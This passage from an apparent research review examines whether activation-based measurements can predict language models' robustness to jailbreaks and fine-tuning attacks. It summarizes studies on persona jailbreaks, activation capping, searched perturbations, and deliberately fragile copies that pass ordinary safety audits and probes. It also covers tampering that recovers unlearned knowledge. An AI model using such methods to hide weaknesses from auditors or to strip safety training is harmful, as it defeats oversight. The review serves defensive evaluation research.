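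The text of the conversation might predict as much as the projection does. In separate conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that a summary of the user's latest message, computed by a small language model, accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the projection of the reply. A classifier given only the role prompt might do as well as the projection, and would be more likely to distinguish angel roles from demon roles.

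Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 percent of the harmful questions. With jailbreaks that assigned them a harmful persona, the rate was 65.3 to 88.5 percent. When nearly every model refuses nearly every plain request, the refusal rate is of little use for predicting which ones will give harmful answers under a jailbreak, so an internal score would have more room to improve the prediction.

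Lu and colleagues also intervened on the axis with activation capping, which raises an activation's projection to a threshold τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves the activation alone. With τ = 5, a projection of 3 becomes 5 and a projection of 7 stays at 7. In Qwen and Llama, capping at several layers reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The team chose the layers and threshold partly by their effect on these jailbreaks, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones.

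Capping is good evidence that position on the axis affects whether persona jailbreaks work. But these attacks target the model's persona, which is what the axis measures. Chua and colleagues found that persona, rewriting and code attacks disturbed the activations in different ways, and an attack that leaves the assistant persona in place might succeed without moving the activations along the axis.

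### Testing whether a trained persona holds

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested the robustness of trained personas directly from the models' behavior. They trained 11 personas into each of three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The personas included a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

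Each persona had about ten statements written in the first person, such as a humorous assistant saying that it is not afraid to tease. A larger model answered prompts while following these statements, and a smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained on them.

Maiya and colleagues then used adversarial prompts designed to break superficial role play. They report that the trained personas held up better than personas produced by a system prompt or by activation steering. Steering directly moves the activations along the persona's direction, by as much as the researcher chooses, so the result suggests that robustness depends on how a model comes to have a projection as well as on how large the projection is. However, the comparison did not match the size of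 the projection across methods.

Their measure of character was also behavioral. They asked each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and another model judged from the response which one it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how strongly each model preferred them. The average rank correlation between the three models' preferences rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it. Training on the same persona therefore gave models from different developers similar preferences, but this result doesn't show how well the persona resists attack.

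The 33 trained models are public, so they could be used to run the most important test missing from the persona literature. The test would measure how far training moved each model along its persona's vector, attack all 33, and check whether the models that moved furthest were the hardest to break. Comparing one persona across the three base models, and the 11 personas within one base model, would show whether any prediction holds between base models, between personas, or both.

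### Prediction from responses alone

An internal score is worth the extra work of computing it only if it predicts better than a simpler method. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts a model's attack success rate from the model's outputs, so its method also works on models whose weights are private. The paper tests the method on 79 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to large commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

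The method relies on models that have already been fully tested. Every model answers the same small set of prompts, and an embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance between two models is the size of the difference between their answers' vectors, taken over all the prompts. The method then places the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible, and predicts a new model's attack success rate from its position relative to the tested ones.

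Suppose the five nearest models have success rates of 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40 percent, which average 24 percent. If the attacker succeeds on 3 of 10 prompts on the new model, the direct estimate is 30 percent. Weighting the 24 and 30 percent estimates equally gives 27 percent. Helm and colleagues learned the weights from the tested models. The direct estimate's weight averaged 11 percent with one prompt and 73 percent with 50 prompts.

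They trained on 50 models and tested on the other 29, repeating this over 200 random splits. The full set had 2,622 prompts, nearly all attacks. With 50 of these prompts, the combined method identified the most susceptible quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. The map alone reached 0.87. With more prompts, counting the new model's failures did about as well as the combined method.

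The reason is sampling error. If attacks succeed 20 percent of the time, an estimate from 5 prompts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, compared with less than 6 for an estimate from 50 prompts, so the other models help most when the sample is tiny.

The team also used a baseline that N-GLARE and RAS lack, the average success rate of other models from the same provider. The combined method matched or beat it with as few as two prompts. Harmless prompts worked about as well for building the map as a typical category of harmful ones. A model's style on ordinary questions may reveal which other models it resembles, and models with similar training tend to have similar weaknesses. That would be enough for prediction without explaining why a model is robust.

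All the attacks were fixed prompts taken from the last turns of longer attacks, and the 50 sampled prompts belonged to the same set used to compute the success rate. The 0.94 therefore does not show how well the method would predict success under adaptive attack. Within those limits, a researcher who wants to show that activations add something would have to beat a demanding baseline, the count of failures on 50 attack prompts, which takes a few minutes to compute on a small model.

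The map would not help the laboratory much, because nobody has a collection of intent-following models with known robustness to compare its copies with. The laboratory could still test each copy with 50 attacks. If 10 succeeded against one copy and 25 against the other, the gap of 30 percentage points would be more than three times its standard error. The laboratory would then know more about the copies' robustness to those attacks than it could yet learn from any of these internal scores.

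## Tests that search for the perturbation that breaks a behavior

Ablation and steering change a model's activations along a direction the researcher chose in advance, so a badly chosen direction can make a fragile behavior look robust, as happened in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues. A researcher can instead search automatically for the smallest change to the activations that makes the behavior fail, or fine-tune the model and count the training steps until the behavior fails.

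Suppose a model refuses as long as an internal score stays above 0, and the score on one request is 6. Moving the activation by 1 along a first coordinate lowers the score by 3, and moving it by 1 along a second lowers it by 4. Ending the refusal takes a move of 2 along the first coordinate alone or 1.5 along the second alone. But moving along both in the proportions 3 to 4 lowers the score by 5 per unit of distance, so a move of 1.2 is enough. A researcher who tested only the first coordinate would overestimate the shortest distance to failure by two thirds.

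Models respond nonlinearly to changes in their activations, and a search can miss the smallest change that breaks the behavior, so an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence of robustness. Researchers usually limit the size of the change and count how often the search succeeds within that limit. They also have to judge the model's answers after each change. Such a test is a behavioral test of an edited model, and it takes more work than computing d′.

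### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, use this kind of search to compute a score. For each harmful request, they first record the model's normal answer, y. A search then looks for a perturbation δ, a change to the activations at one layer, that makes the model more likely to comply without exceeding a size limit. The model answers again, giving y′, and a small model trained to rate harmlessness scores both answers. The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) is the safety lost per unit of perturbation:

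LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (ln(1 + ‖δ‖) + ξ)

S is the harmlessness rating, ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model's score is the median over all requests.

Because of the logarithm, the LVS is only loosely a "per unit" measure. If the rating falls from 2 to 1 under a perturbation of length 9, the LVS is 1/2.30, or 0.43. If the same fall takes a perturbation of length 99, the LVS is 1/4.61, or 0.22, so a perturbation 11 times as long only halves the score. Jiang and colleagues chose the logarithm so that a few very long perturbations would not dominate the results.

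A low LVS can mean that a model is robust or that it was already harmful. The team's openly harmful comparison models scored close to zero for the second reason. The score also depends on the size of a model's activations, so the team compares it only between versions of the same model. The laboratory's two copies would meet that condition, but each target would need its own rating, so their scores would be no easier to compare than their d′ values.

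### Models that pass ordinary audits

The team modified copies of three safety-trained chat models to show that a model can behave like its safe original and still be much easier to break by perturbing its internals. They then ran the same tests on the originals and the copies. Each cell of the table lists the original's result first and the copy's second.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
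|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests (%) | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 13 / 5 |
| Harmful answers to simple jailbreaks (%) | 7 / 0 | 0 / 33 | 20 / 27 |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
| Harmful answers under a searched perturbation (%) | 3 / 54 | 9 / 86 | 48 / 82 |
| Harmful answers under a random perturbation (%) | 1 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 12 / 7 |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% harmful answers | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |
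| The same, with unfamiliar training data | 20 / 13.3 | 11.7 / 5 | 18.3 / 5 |

On direct requests, the copies were at least as safe as the originals. The jailbreak results were mixed and came from only 15 prompts. The largest gap, on Llama, was 5 successes against none. The LVS was 2.5 to 3.1 times higher in the copies. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, this increase was clear on Gemma and Llama but could have been chance on Qwen. The searched perturbations, which a separate classifier judged, showed a clear difference on all three models.

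A fixed probe also failed to distinguish the versions. The team trained it on each original model to separate refusals from compliant answers, and its AUROC was about 1.0 on both the original and the copy. But the probe used activations averaged over the answer, and refusals and compliant answers contain very different words, so we can infer little from a perfect score about how close the model was to complying.

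Measuring at another position might have exposed the copies. At the last token of the request, in a middle layer, their activations had moved 98 to 99 percent of the way from the original model's average to that of an openly harmful model. The team points out that an ordinary auditor could not compute this, because it requires a harmful version of the model for comparison. A laboratory with access to the weights could train one. The study shows that a standard probe can miss a serious weakness, but leaves open whether measuring at a better position could find such weaknesses without perturbing the model.

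### What the random perturbations control for

A large enough perturbation in any direction will disrupt a model, so the team repeated the test with random perturbations of the same size. If the perturbation found by the search produces harmful answers and the random ones don't, the model is vulnerable to particular directions rather than to noise in general.

This control is useful only for fairly small perturbations. Jiang's team also steered the modified Qwen copy along a random direction, which produced harmful answers to at most 12 percent of requests at moderate strengths but 92 percent at the greatest strength. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that large random perturbations could break the refusals of aligned chat models on most prompts, if success at any one layer counted. *Angular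 Steering* (2025) changes behavior by rotating activations within a plane, and rotating them within a random plane had little or no effect on five of six models. A random control thus needs to match the searched perturbation in size and in how the researcher applies it.

The search's results also depend on how the attack is limited. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted attacks on a model's input embeddings essentially always succeeded, whatever the defense. Successful attacks barely changed the embeddings' length or direction, so limiting the size of the change might not have stopped them. The researchers instead restricted how much of each embedding the attacker could control. Two defenses could rank differently under the two limits.

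A search tailored to each prompt will usually succeed more often than random perturbations on any model, so this result does not show that a model is unusually fragile. On the original Qwen model, the search succeeded on 48 percent of requests and random perturbations on 12 percent. To find out which of its two copies is more robust, the laboratory would have to compare them under the same search.

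### Five released models

Jiang's team audited five released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to see whether the gap exists in models that weren't built to show it. Four were safety-trained, and the fifth, Dolphin, was a Llama model whose makers had removed much of its safety training. The team also steered each model away from refusal along its own refusal direction and compared this with steering along a random direction. The table shows the percentage of 60 harmful requests that received harmful answers.

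| Model | No change | Searched perturbation | Random perturbation | Refusal-direction steering | Random steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 | 23 | 15 | 27 | 13 |
| Dolphin | 73 | 92 | 87 | 80 | 83 |

Only Qwen showed a statistically clear weakness in a particular direction. It gave harmful answers to 16 requests when steered along its refusal direction and to 8 when steered along a random one. The effect of the perturbation found by search did not differ clearly from that of its random control on any of the safety-trained models. Dolphin failed with almost any perturbation, and it usually failed even when no perturbation was applied.

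On these five models, the search produced almost the same ranking as direct requests did. Qwen and Dolphin gave the most harmful answers without any perturbation, and they were also the easiest to break with one. Five models are too few to show how common hidden weaknesses are.

### How soon fine-tuning breaks the behavior

Fine-tuning onset is the number of training steps before harmful answers reach a chosen rate, which was 80 percent in Jiang's experiments. When the harmful training data came from the same source the team had used to build the modified copies, the copies reached that rate by step 5 in every run, while the originals needed 10 to 25 steps on average. With data from a different source, the copies needed 5 to 13 steps and the originals 12 to 20. The copies still reached the rate sooner, but on Gemma the ratio of the original's onset to the copy's fell from 2 to 1.5. Since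 the team tested the models only every 5 steps, a copy with a recorded onset of 5 could have reached 80 percent after the first step.

The point at which a model breaks is more informative than the final result, because nearly every model eventually breaks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, and counted only attacks that preserved most of a model's general knowledge. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that made it most harmful, and every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to break.

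Their set also included a released Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting, the defense that allowed no harmful answers in Jiang's audit, but fine-tuning still broke it. For models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in general, perturbing the embeddings did much less damage than fine-tuning. Resistance to one kind of internal change therefore poorly predicts resistance to another, which fits the comparison of defenses by Brugere and colleagues.

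A weaker fine-tuning attack can reveal differences that don't appear under a strong one. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses against a weakened attack. On Qwen 3 8B, one reduced harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, neither defense kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the three models tested. The defense that worked on Qwen probably slowed the attack without stopping it. Measuring harmfulness throughout fine-tuning would show this, but a single test at the end could miss it.

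Onset is best compared within one experiment. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) warns that fine-tuning attacks are hard to compare across papers because the models, data and training settings differ. For instance, ten training steps use 80 examples at 8 per step, but 640 at 64 per step. Even within one experiment, onset may mostly reflect how much training the behavior received. In *LoX* (2025), attacks after later fine-tuning succeeded 33 percent of the time on a model aligned with 22,500 examples, compared with 15 percent on one aligned with 65,600. The laboratory would need to give its two targets similar amounts of training before it could attribute a difference in onset to the targets themselves.

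Fragility of this kind also appears in models trained by ordinary methods. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1, aligned by training on preferences between answers, that gave no harmful answers on a standard set of requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it gave harmful answers to 67 percent of those requests. After 5,000 examples the figure was 68 percent, so almost all the damage came early. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also found that the safety produced by its training method did not survive fine-tuning, even on harmless data alone. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model deliberately made fragile, whose safety fell sharply after a single harmless update. A perfect refusal rate therefore does not imply that the behavior will withstand much fine-tuning. Whether a behavior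 that does withstand it also resists adversarial prompts is a separate question.

### Tampering as a predictor of attacks through prompts

The largest test of that question concerns unlearning, training meant to remove a capability from a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of biology that someone could misuse. They saved eight checkpoints per method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. Five of their 11 attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings or later activations, pruning its weights, or fine-tuning it. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of the suppressed knowledge.

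The team ran a principal component analysis on a table of attack success, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. Three components explained 89 percent of the variation. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have explained only about 27 percent, so a model that was weak against one attack was often weak against others.

Some of this agreement may come from the choice of models. A checkpoint that has barely unlearned anything has little for any attack to recover, so all the attacks will score low on it. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving such checkpoints less weight. But the 65 models came from about nine training runs and one base model, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

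The success of prompt attacks correlated with the success of four kinds of tampering: perturbing the embeddings, perturbing later activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a better conservative estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover. The stronger of two such fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

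A stricter test used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only some members of the team had seen. The correlations were weaker, although pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted the attack's success to some extent. The cautious estimate held for 60 of the 65 models, but it was loose. The best tampering attack brought two of the unlearned models to almost equal accuracy, 65 and 64 percent, while the best prompt attack brought them to 30 and 39 percent. An evaluator with only the tampering results would not have known that prompts worked much better on the second model.

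The team also checked whether adding tampering results improves predictions based on prompt attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation with the worst prompt attack rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering. However, each figure appears to come from the best combination of four attacks. Allowing tampering adds combinations without removing any, so some of the gain may come from having more to choose from. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack.

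Predictions also did not carry over well to a different test of biological knowledge. After correcting for the models' scores on the first test, tampering success was mostly a weak predictor on the second. If the laboratory breaks its intent-following copy on one set of questions, it might therefore learn little about how the copy behaves on another.

Refusal is closer to the laboratory's problem than unlearning is, but the evidence on it is more limited. Che's team repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which had refusal training. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt attack on all but one of the nine. The success of tampering attacks did not clearly correlate with the success of the five prompt attacks, but it did correlate with the success of a proprietary multi-turn attack. Nine models are too few to make either correlation result firm.

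### Weakness to internal changes and weakness to prompts

As with ablation, the main objection to these tests is that prompts can change the activations in only some ways. Suppose two models both have an activation of (0, 0) on a harmful request. Model A complies if the first coordinate reaches 1, and model B complies if the second reaches 3. A search would find a distance of 1 for A and 3 for B, making B look three times as robust. But if prompts can move only the second coordinate, by up to 4, they can break B but not A.

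Xie and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen in practice, since one version of DeepRefusal resisted the code attack but not removal of the refusal direction. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that prompts alone could exploit the weakness in their copies. They did find some overlap when they used GCG on the two versions of Llama, where it succeeded on 52 percent of 25 requests against the copy and 16 percent against the original. The difference is clear, but it comes from one pair of models, and the copy was built to be fragile.

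One argument for searching activations is that it can find problems that searches over text miss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that searching for adversarial text is a hard discrete problem, so it is unclear how to check that a model has become robust to jailbreaks. Activations vary continuously, which makes them much easier to search. Theory also gives some support for a connection between robustness to internal perturbations and robustness to adversarial text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound on vulnerability to jailbreak prompts that falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. This helps explain why such training works, but it does not show that a model with a lower LVS will be harder to jailbreak.

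A stronger form of the reply is that an internal search bounds the worst case. A prompt affects a later layer only through the activations it produces at earlier ones. If the search allowed every change that a prompt could cause, and none of those changes could break the behavior, then no prompt could break it either. Both conditions are hard to meet. Jailbreaks that rewrite a request can move the activations a long way, so a search limited to small changes does not cover them. A limit large enough to cover them would probably also allow changes that break every model. No search is exhaustive, so failing to find a damaging perturbation does not prove that none exists. The cautious estimates from fine-tuning are therefore an empirical pattern that held for most of Che's models and may not hold for others.

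The objection is much weaker if the laboratory plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then carry out the attacks that the tests measure, by editing the activations or fine-tuning the model. If users could reach the model only through prompts, a low distance to failure in one copy would be a reason to attack that copy harder with prompts, but it would not show which copy is more robust.

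## What validation would require

To replace some of its attacks with a measurement, a laboratory would need evidence that the measurement predicts the results of attacks on models not yet attacked. None of the studies discussed so far provides this evidence for a direction in a language model's activations. Two older lines of research show what such evidence would involve and how easily a plausible measurement can fail. In one, researchers looked for quantities that predict how well image classifiers perform on new images. In the other, they studied whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit the model to change that fact.

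### Enough models, trained in different ways

A claim that a measurement ranks models by robustness needs many models with the same target, trained by different methods, on different data and for different lengths of time. With only a few models, even a high correlation is weak evidence. The usual 95 percent interval for a correlation r across n independent models comes from converting r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

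which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.7, z is 0.867. With 8 models the standard error is 0.447, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives values of z from −0.009 to 1.744. Converted back, these are correlations of about −0.01 and 0.94. With 30 models, the interval is about 0.45 to 0.85. Eight models therefore can't rule out that the measurement and robustness are unrelated. Thirty can, but the measurement might still account for as little as a fifth of the variation in robustness or as much as 70 percent of it.

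Trying several measurements makes a small sample even more misleading. Suppose a researcher tries 20 measurements on 8 models, and all 20 are unrelated to robustness and to one another. The chance that at least one has a correlation with robustness of at least 0.7, positive or negative, is about 66 percent. With 30 models, the chance is below 1 in 1,000. Both signs count because a strong steering vector might plausibly mean that the behavior is firm or that it is easy to suppress, so a researcher could mistake either result for a discovery.

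Saving more checkpoints does not solve the problem, because checkpoints of one run resemble each other. Suppose any two checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of 0.9 in the measurement and also in robustness. For testing whether the two quantities are related at all, 64 checkpoints, eight from each of eight runs, are then worth only about

64 / (1 + 7 × 0.9²) ≈ 10

independent models. The 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues attacked had this structure. Repeating one training recipe with new random seeds helps to estimate noise, but it may produce little variation in robustness for a measurement to predict.

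### Lessons from image classifiers

Even with many models, any quantity that grows with the amount of training may seem to predict robustness. Researchers faced the same difficulty in explaining why some neural networks generalize better than others. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 of the measures theorists had proposed. Each measure was supposed to rise with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new images and its error on the images it trained on. (Yiding Jiang is not the Enyi Jiang whose team devised the Latent Vulnerability Score.) They trained a network for every combination of seven training settings with three values each, or 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000.

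One way to score a measure is Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. This score can be misleading, as a hypothetical example with four networks shows.

| Network | Generalization gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, low learning rate | 10 | 8 |
| Shallow, high learning rate | 9 | 9 |
| Deep, low learning rate | 4 | 3 |
| Deep, high learning rate | 3 | 4 |

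The measure ranks four of the six pairs correctly, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. But all four of those pairs compare a shallow network with a deep one. In the two pairs it ranks incorrectly, the networks differ only in learning rate.

The controlled version of τ compares only networks that differ in a single setting. It computes τ separately for each setting and averages the results. In the example, τ is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so their average, the controlled correlation, is 0. On the real networks, a measure that reflected depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 but a controlled correlation of only 0.11.

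The table gives both scores for some of the measures.

| Measure | τ | Controlled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

Sharpness reflects how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10 percent when a search picks the most damaging change. Of the measures here, it is the most similar to the searches for damaging changes to activations, and it did best. The path norm measures the size of the weights along all routes from input to output. The spectral bound uses the largest singular values of each layer. In theory, higher values of this bound allow worse generalization, but the networks with higher values tended to generalize better.

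Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected that even a controlled average can hide failures. They tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 2 versus 3. They used ten random seeds for each setting and made about 1.6 million comparisons. They judged each measure by the pair of settings on which it did worst, and every measure had at least one pair on which it picked the wrong network every time. Most measures predicted the effect of a larger training set well, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing depth or width.

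They also discarded comparisons in which the networks' generalization differed by less than the noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs of settings that differed in width. Similarly, a study of robustness that ranked models whose attack success rates differed by a percentage point or two would mostly measure noise.

The two measures at the top of the table have done poorly in later tests. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of sharpness, mostly on transformers, the kind of network that language models use. Across 56 image models trained from scratch, sharpness had a near-zero or negative correlation with test error. In several experiments, sharper models did better on out-of-distribution images. Sharpness tended to correlate instead with training settings such as the learning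 rate.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that switching the optimizer or changing the learning rate tenfold could change the path norm by several orders of magnitude, even though test error barely changed. The same change in learning rate also reversed the path norm's trend as they corrupted more of the training labels. They ask anyone who proposes a new measure to check for this kind of fragility.

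The methods of these studies have held up better than the measures, and researchers could apply those methods directly to refusal. They would compare models that differ only in training method, only in data or only in amount of training, and report the worst result alongside the average. They would also vary training details that barely affect robustness and check that the measurement also barely changes.

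### Equal behavior before the attack

Jiang and Neyshabur's team stopped training each network at the same training loss, because differences in loss would have helped to predict the gap. The equivalent for language models is to compare ones that follow the target about equally often on ordinary prompts. Otherwise, a measurement can look predictive only because it detects which models have lost their refusal, as may have happened with the whole-model scores.

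The modified copies that Enyi Jiang's team built would make a good first test, since they are at least as safe as their originals on direct requests but much easier to break. The team trained each copy to comply when one fixed vector, only 6 percent as long as a typical activation, is added at a middle layer. A proposed signature should distinguish a copy from its original without using that vector. Success would still be limited evidence, since all the copies were made fragile in the same way and other models may have different weaknesses.

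### A fixed measurement and fresh attacks

Before running the attacks, researchers should fix the measurement, including the examples, layer, token position, formula and expected sign. Otherwise, with 112 candidate directions in each of Chang's models, they could easily find a correlation by chance. If they need some attack results to choose a layer, they can choose it using one group of models and test the measurement on another.

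The attacks should be new to the models and adapted to each one, with the same query limit for every model. They should include several types, because the ranking of defenses depends on the attack. Che and colleagues built attacks that had to work on any question. An attack fitted to a single question might succeed by dictating the answer, without recovering any of the suppressed knowledge. The same precaution would suit tests of intent-following, since a string that forces one particular reply does not show that the model has stopped following its user's intent.

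A model should not count as robust if it resists attacks by becoming useless. Brugere and colleagues guarded against this by measuring over-refusal, coherence and general ability, but other targets need equivalent checks. If an intent-following model answered every request by asking what the user meant, its misreadings would be hard to detect. A model with fixed values could hold to them by declining every difficult request.

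The results also vary with the training run and the attack run. For their benchmark, Brugere's team trained each defense with three random seeds and repeated the attacks with three seeds. Earlier evaluations of these defenses varied only the training seed or only the attack seed. If attack success varies mostly between training runs, adding training runs will improve the study, but adding attack prompts will not.

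### Baselines, from chance to the best possible score

Researchers need to compare each measurement with the same measurement on the base model, because separation may exist before training. They also need to compare it with chance. For steering and ablation, they can use matched random directions. For separability, they can shuffle the labels on the examples, find a new direction from the shuffled groups, and repeat the whole measurement to see how large a value the procedure gives by chance.

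Knowing the best possible score also helps, because it can be well below 1. Jiang and Neyshabur's team scored a hypothetical predictor that returned each network's true generalization gap plus a small random error. With a typical error of 2 percentage points, its controlled correlation was only 0.487, because many of the networks had similar gaps. For robustness, researchers could split the attack prompts into two halves and use each model's results on one half to predict its results on the other. If the two sets of results correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between a measurement and robustness is a good result.

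### Prediction beyond a behavioral score

Suppose a measurement passes all of these checks and correlates with robustness at 0.6. Suppose also that a count of failures on 50 attack prompts correlates with robustness at 0.8, and that the measurement and the count correlate with each other at 0.7. The share of the variation in robustness that the two explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

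where r₁ and r₂ are the two predictors' correlations with robustness and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The count alone explains 0.8², or 0.64. Adding the measurement raises this only to 0.643, so computing it would be a waste of effort. If the measurement and the count correlated at only 0.2, the two together would explain 0.84, and the same measurement would be very useful.

Researchers need to calculate this gain on models that they did not use to fit the prediction, because adding any predictor can only raise R² on the models used for fitting. With 8 models and a starting R² of 0.64, a column of random numbers would raise R² by 0.06 on average, far more than the measurement did in the example.

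Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran this kind of test on a different question in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). A method called causal tracing estimates where a language model holds a fact, such as the country that Paris is in. The researcher adds noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations at a few layers. The tracing effect at those layers is larger when this brings back more of the right answer. Earlier researchers had used average tracing results to choose which layers to edit to change the model's answer.

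Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They edited each fact at several layers and compared the success of the edit with the tracing effect for that fact at that layer. If tracing shows where to edit, the two should rise together. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. They then predicted edit success from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both:

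| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

This test may have left tracing little to explain. Average edit success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so the high R² for layer choice may come mostly from failures at that one layer. The team also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, layer choice explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

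Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, so the best place to change a fact may not be where the model carries it. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong about where the model carries the fact. Similarly, a direction might correctly describe how a model represents refusal without helping to predict which attack will remove it.

A successful edit can also make the location a researcher chose seem more important than it is. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a 2025 follow-up, edited attention heads that probes had linked to truthfulness. The edits changed the model's behavior as expected, but the best possible edits to randomly chosen heads worked just as well. Researchers should therefore optimize the edits in a random baseline as much as the edits to the real candidate.

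Localization helps in some cases. On one Qwen model, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) confined corrective fine-tuning to layers that earlier tests had identified. This met the paper's criteria with 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper made predictions for each of its comparisons across five model families and describes the outcome as "a map, not a rule".

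### Changing the measured quantity

A measurement can predict robustness without influencing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from linear classifiers, where a correct upper bound on the error on new data can depend on the length of the weight vector. Multiplying a trained classifier's weights by ten makes the vector ten times longer but changes none of the predictions. The length was a by-product of how the training method responded to the data, so it was informative only while that method stayed the same.

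Testing whether the measured quantity influences robustness requires changing that quantity and then attacking the model, as the comparison of INSEP with and without its separability term did. In that comparison, lower separability was associated with greater resistance to some weight edits, the opposite of what a laboratory would expect if it treated high separability as a cause of robustness. Testing several strengths of the term is better than testing one, because robustness should change by degrees if the quantity influences it. The compared models should also match on ordinary behavior, and a third model should be trained with a term that changes an unrelated direction by a similar amount. Without that third model, the extra training pressure might explain the result.

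Jiang and Neyshabur's team warn that a failed test of this kind can be hard to interpret, because the added term may make training more difficult, or ordinary training may already push the quantity in the same direction.

A measurement that predicts well but fails this test could still be useful for models trained much like those in the study. The laboratory would have less reason to trust it after changing the training method. Any measurement can also stop predicting robustness once someone optimizes a model or an attack against it.

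### A study for the two targets

The laboratory with an intent-following copy and a fixed-values copy could run such a study, but it would need more than those two models. Starting from one base model, it could combine three training methods, five data mixtures and two amounts of training into 30 recipes. Training each recipe with two seeds for each of the two targets, intent-following and fixed values, would take 120 models. This is a lot of training, but Chang's team trained 150 small models. Because the recipes share methods and data, they are not fully independent, so the interval of 0.45 to 0.85 for 30 models is a best case.

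The training data for the two targets should differ only in the target. Both sets could use the same prompts, with answers of similar length and quality. Suppose one of the fixed values is to present both sides of a public dispute, and a user asks for a speech in favor of a new bypass. The intent-following models would learn to write the one-sided speech the user plainly wants, while the fixed-values models would learn to write a speech that also makes the case against the bypass.

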